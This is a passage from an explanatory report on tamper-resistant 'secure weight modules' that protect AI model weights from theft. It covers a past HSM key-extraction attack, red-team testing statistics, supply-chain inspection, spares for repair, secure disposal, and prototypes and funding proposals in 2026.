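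Petrie and Aarne mention a successful attack on an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted the keys through the device's banking software, not its enclosure. They needed about 20 minutes of access to the device, one user's permission to combine parts of keys, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

The 4758's level 4 certificate covered its hardware and basic start-up software, but not the banking application. A secure weight module could fail in the same way if its enclosure were sound but one of its commands leaked the weights. Sommerhalder warns that an HSM certificate applies only to the device and does not guarantee that the keys are secure, because key management matters just as much.

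### Testing against a state

A more convincing test would be to pay a skilled team to try to steal the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose specifications for such exercises that give the attackers insider credentials, physical access and full knowledge of the design. They say no commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 attacker, and suggest using government-led teams that draw on secret intelligence. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and they disclose that they could benefit from these recommendations.

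The testers would need many devices. If they attack 20 and all 20 erase their data in time, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a success. At $30,000 per accelerator, the hardware would cost $9 million, which is less than 1% of an OC5 operation's budget. The result would still apply only to the methods the testers tried.

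### Manufacture and delivery

Protection has to start before the device is sealed. NIST's notes on SR-9(1), which the SL5 Task Force reprints, apply anti-tamper measures from research and design through disposal. They suggest making designs hard to reverse-engineer and customising components so substitutes are easier to spot.

Alarms built into the main die are harder to leave out of a few chosen chips. A factory makes every copy of a chip with the same masks, which are stencils for its circuits. Removing the alarm from the masks would remove it from thousands of chips, and a laboratory that takes a few of them apart might notice. A separately fitted enclosure is easier to get around for a few chosen accelerators, because someone can alter a single one before another company encloses it.

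The SL5 Standard calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It also recommends lists of approved suppliers to keep out counterfeits. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working under a government contract.

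Inspection and tamper protection can conflict. A mesh that hides the electronics from an intruder also hides them from the buyer, and an inspection X-ray might trigger a radiation sensor meant to detect attacks. The buyer's inspectors could examine the accelerator before the manufacturer seals it, then rely on the enclosure during shipping. If the enclosure generates its own key, the buyer could verify on arrival that nobody had drilled into any of the devices.

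### Repair and updates

If opening a device ends its protection, the simplest policy is never to open it. The owner then needs spare accelerators inside. Suppose a sealed unit needs eight working accelerators for four years, and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year:

| Accelerators inside | Chance that at least eight still work after four years |
|---|---|
| 8 | 19% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 12 | 95% |

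Four spares add 50% to the number of accelerators, far more than the 1–2% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne think developers might ordinarily accept. The owner could use the spares until they are needed as replacements, but most operators would probably prefer to have a trusted workshop open and reseal the unit. This would also require rules to stop someone from disguising tampering as maintenance, and Petrie and Aarne propose researching such rules.

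To allow for repairs, a secure weight module could erase its keys and weights before entering any mode in which a technician can test it. The nShield 5s sets a precedent, since it cannot switch from its certified mode to a non-compliant one without first erasing its unprotected secrets.

Firmware updates change the measurements in a device's attestation report. The owner has to approve the new values before releasing another key, and a thief could try to exploit the changeover. Engineers also need to diagnose faults in a device they cannot open. Gekker and colleagues suggest signed error reports that contain no information about the weights.

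A tamper alarm or a failure can erase the device, so the owner needs another copy of the model. Companies typically keep two or three HSMs with the same keys in different places, according to Sommerhalder. The owner of a secure weight module could store an encrypted backup, but stealing the backup and its key might then be easier than attacking the module.

### Disposal

How to dispose of the module safely depends on how it stores the weights. If they are in encrypted HBM, destroying the key is enough. But permanent write-once memory, such as antifuses, would still contain the whole model when the device was retired, so the owner would have to physically destroy the silicon.

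The owner should also have the manufacturer revoke the device's identity certificate. An attacker can take apart even an empty module to learn the layout of the mesh and sensors, so an organisation that expects an attack by a state should shred old modules instead of selling them.

### Prototypes and funding in 2026

Several companies are working on parts of the problem. In a hiring notice for TamperSec, jonathan h says the company develops secure enclosures for AI hardware and that its product prevents nanometre-scale changes to chips. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* names TamperSec and Earendil as current suppliers but expresses uncertainty about how their products compare with an ideal design. Neither company seems to have published independent test results.

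Marvell, which makes chips and HSMs, plans to run AI models inside a certified HSM. This is the commercial plan closest to a secure weight module. In its announcement, Marvell focuses on protecting medical data and valuable models, and does not say how large a model the device could run.

No maker of data-centre accelerators appears to have publicly committed to sealing and certifying a whole accelerator. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Rubin as the first platform to extend confidential computing across a whole rack, but the SL5 Task Force notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. AMD's Versal TR, with its sensor die, comes closer in physical protection, but it is a smaller chip.

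Public funding is also mostly at the proposal stage. The British research agency ARIA commissioned Petrie and Aarne's report, which outlines a programme of $10 million to $100 million. The programme's enclosure project would adapt existing tamper-evidence methods and take two to ten person-years. Petrie and Aarne give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it themselves to protect model weights.

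Nevo is less confident in the market. A company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and it may fall behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security and they don't. Nevo wants the US government to license or release some of its anti-tamper technology, parts of which it has kept secret, and to set up laboratories for attacking AI hardware. Sharing the technology could save years if it works at an accelerator's size and temperature, but only people with access to the secret work can judge whether it does.
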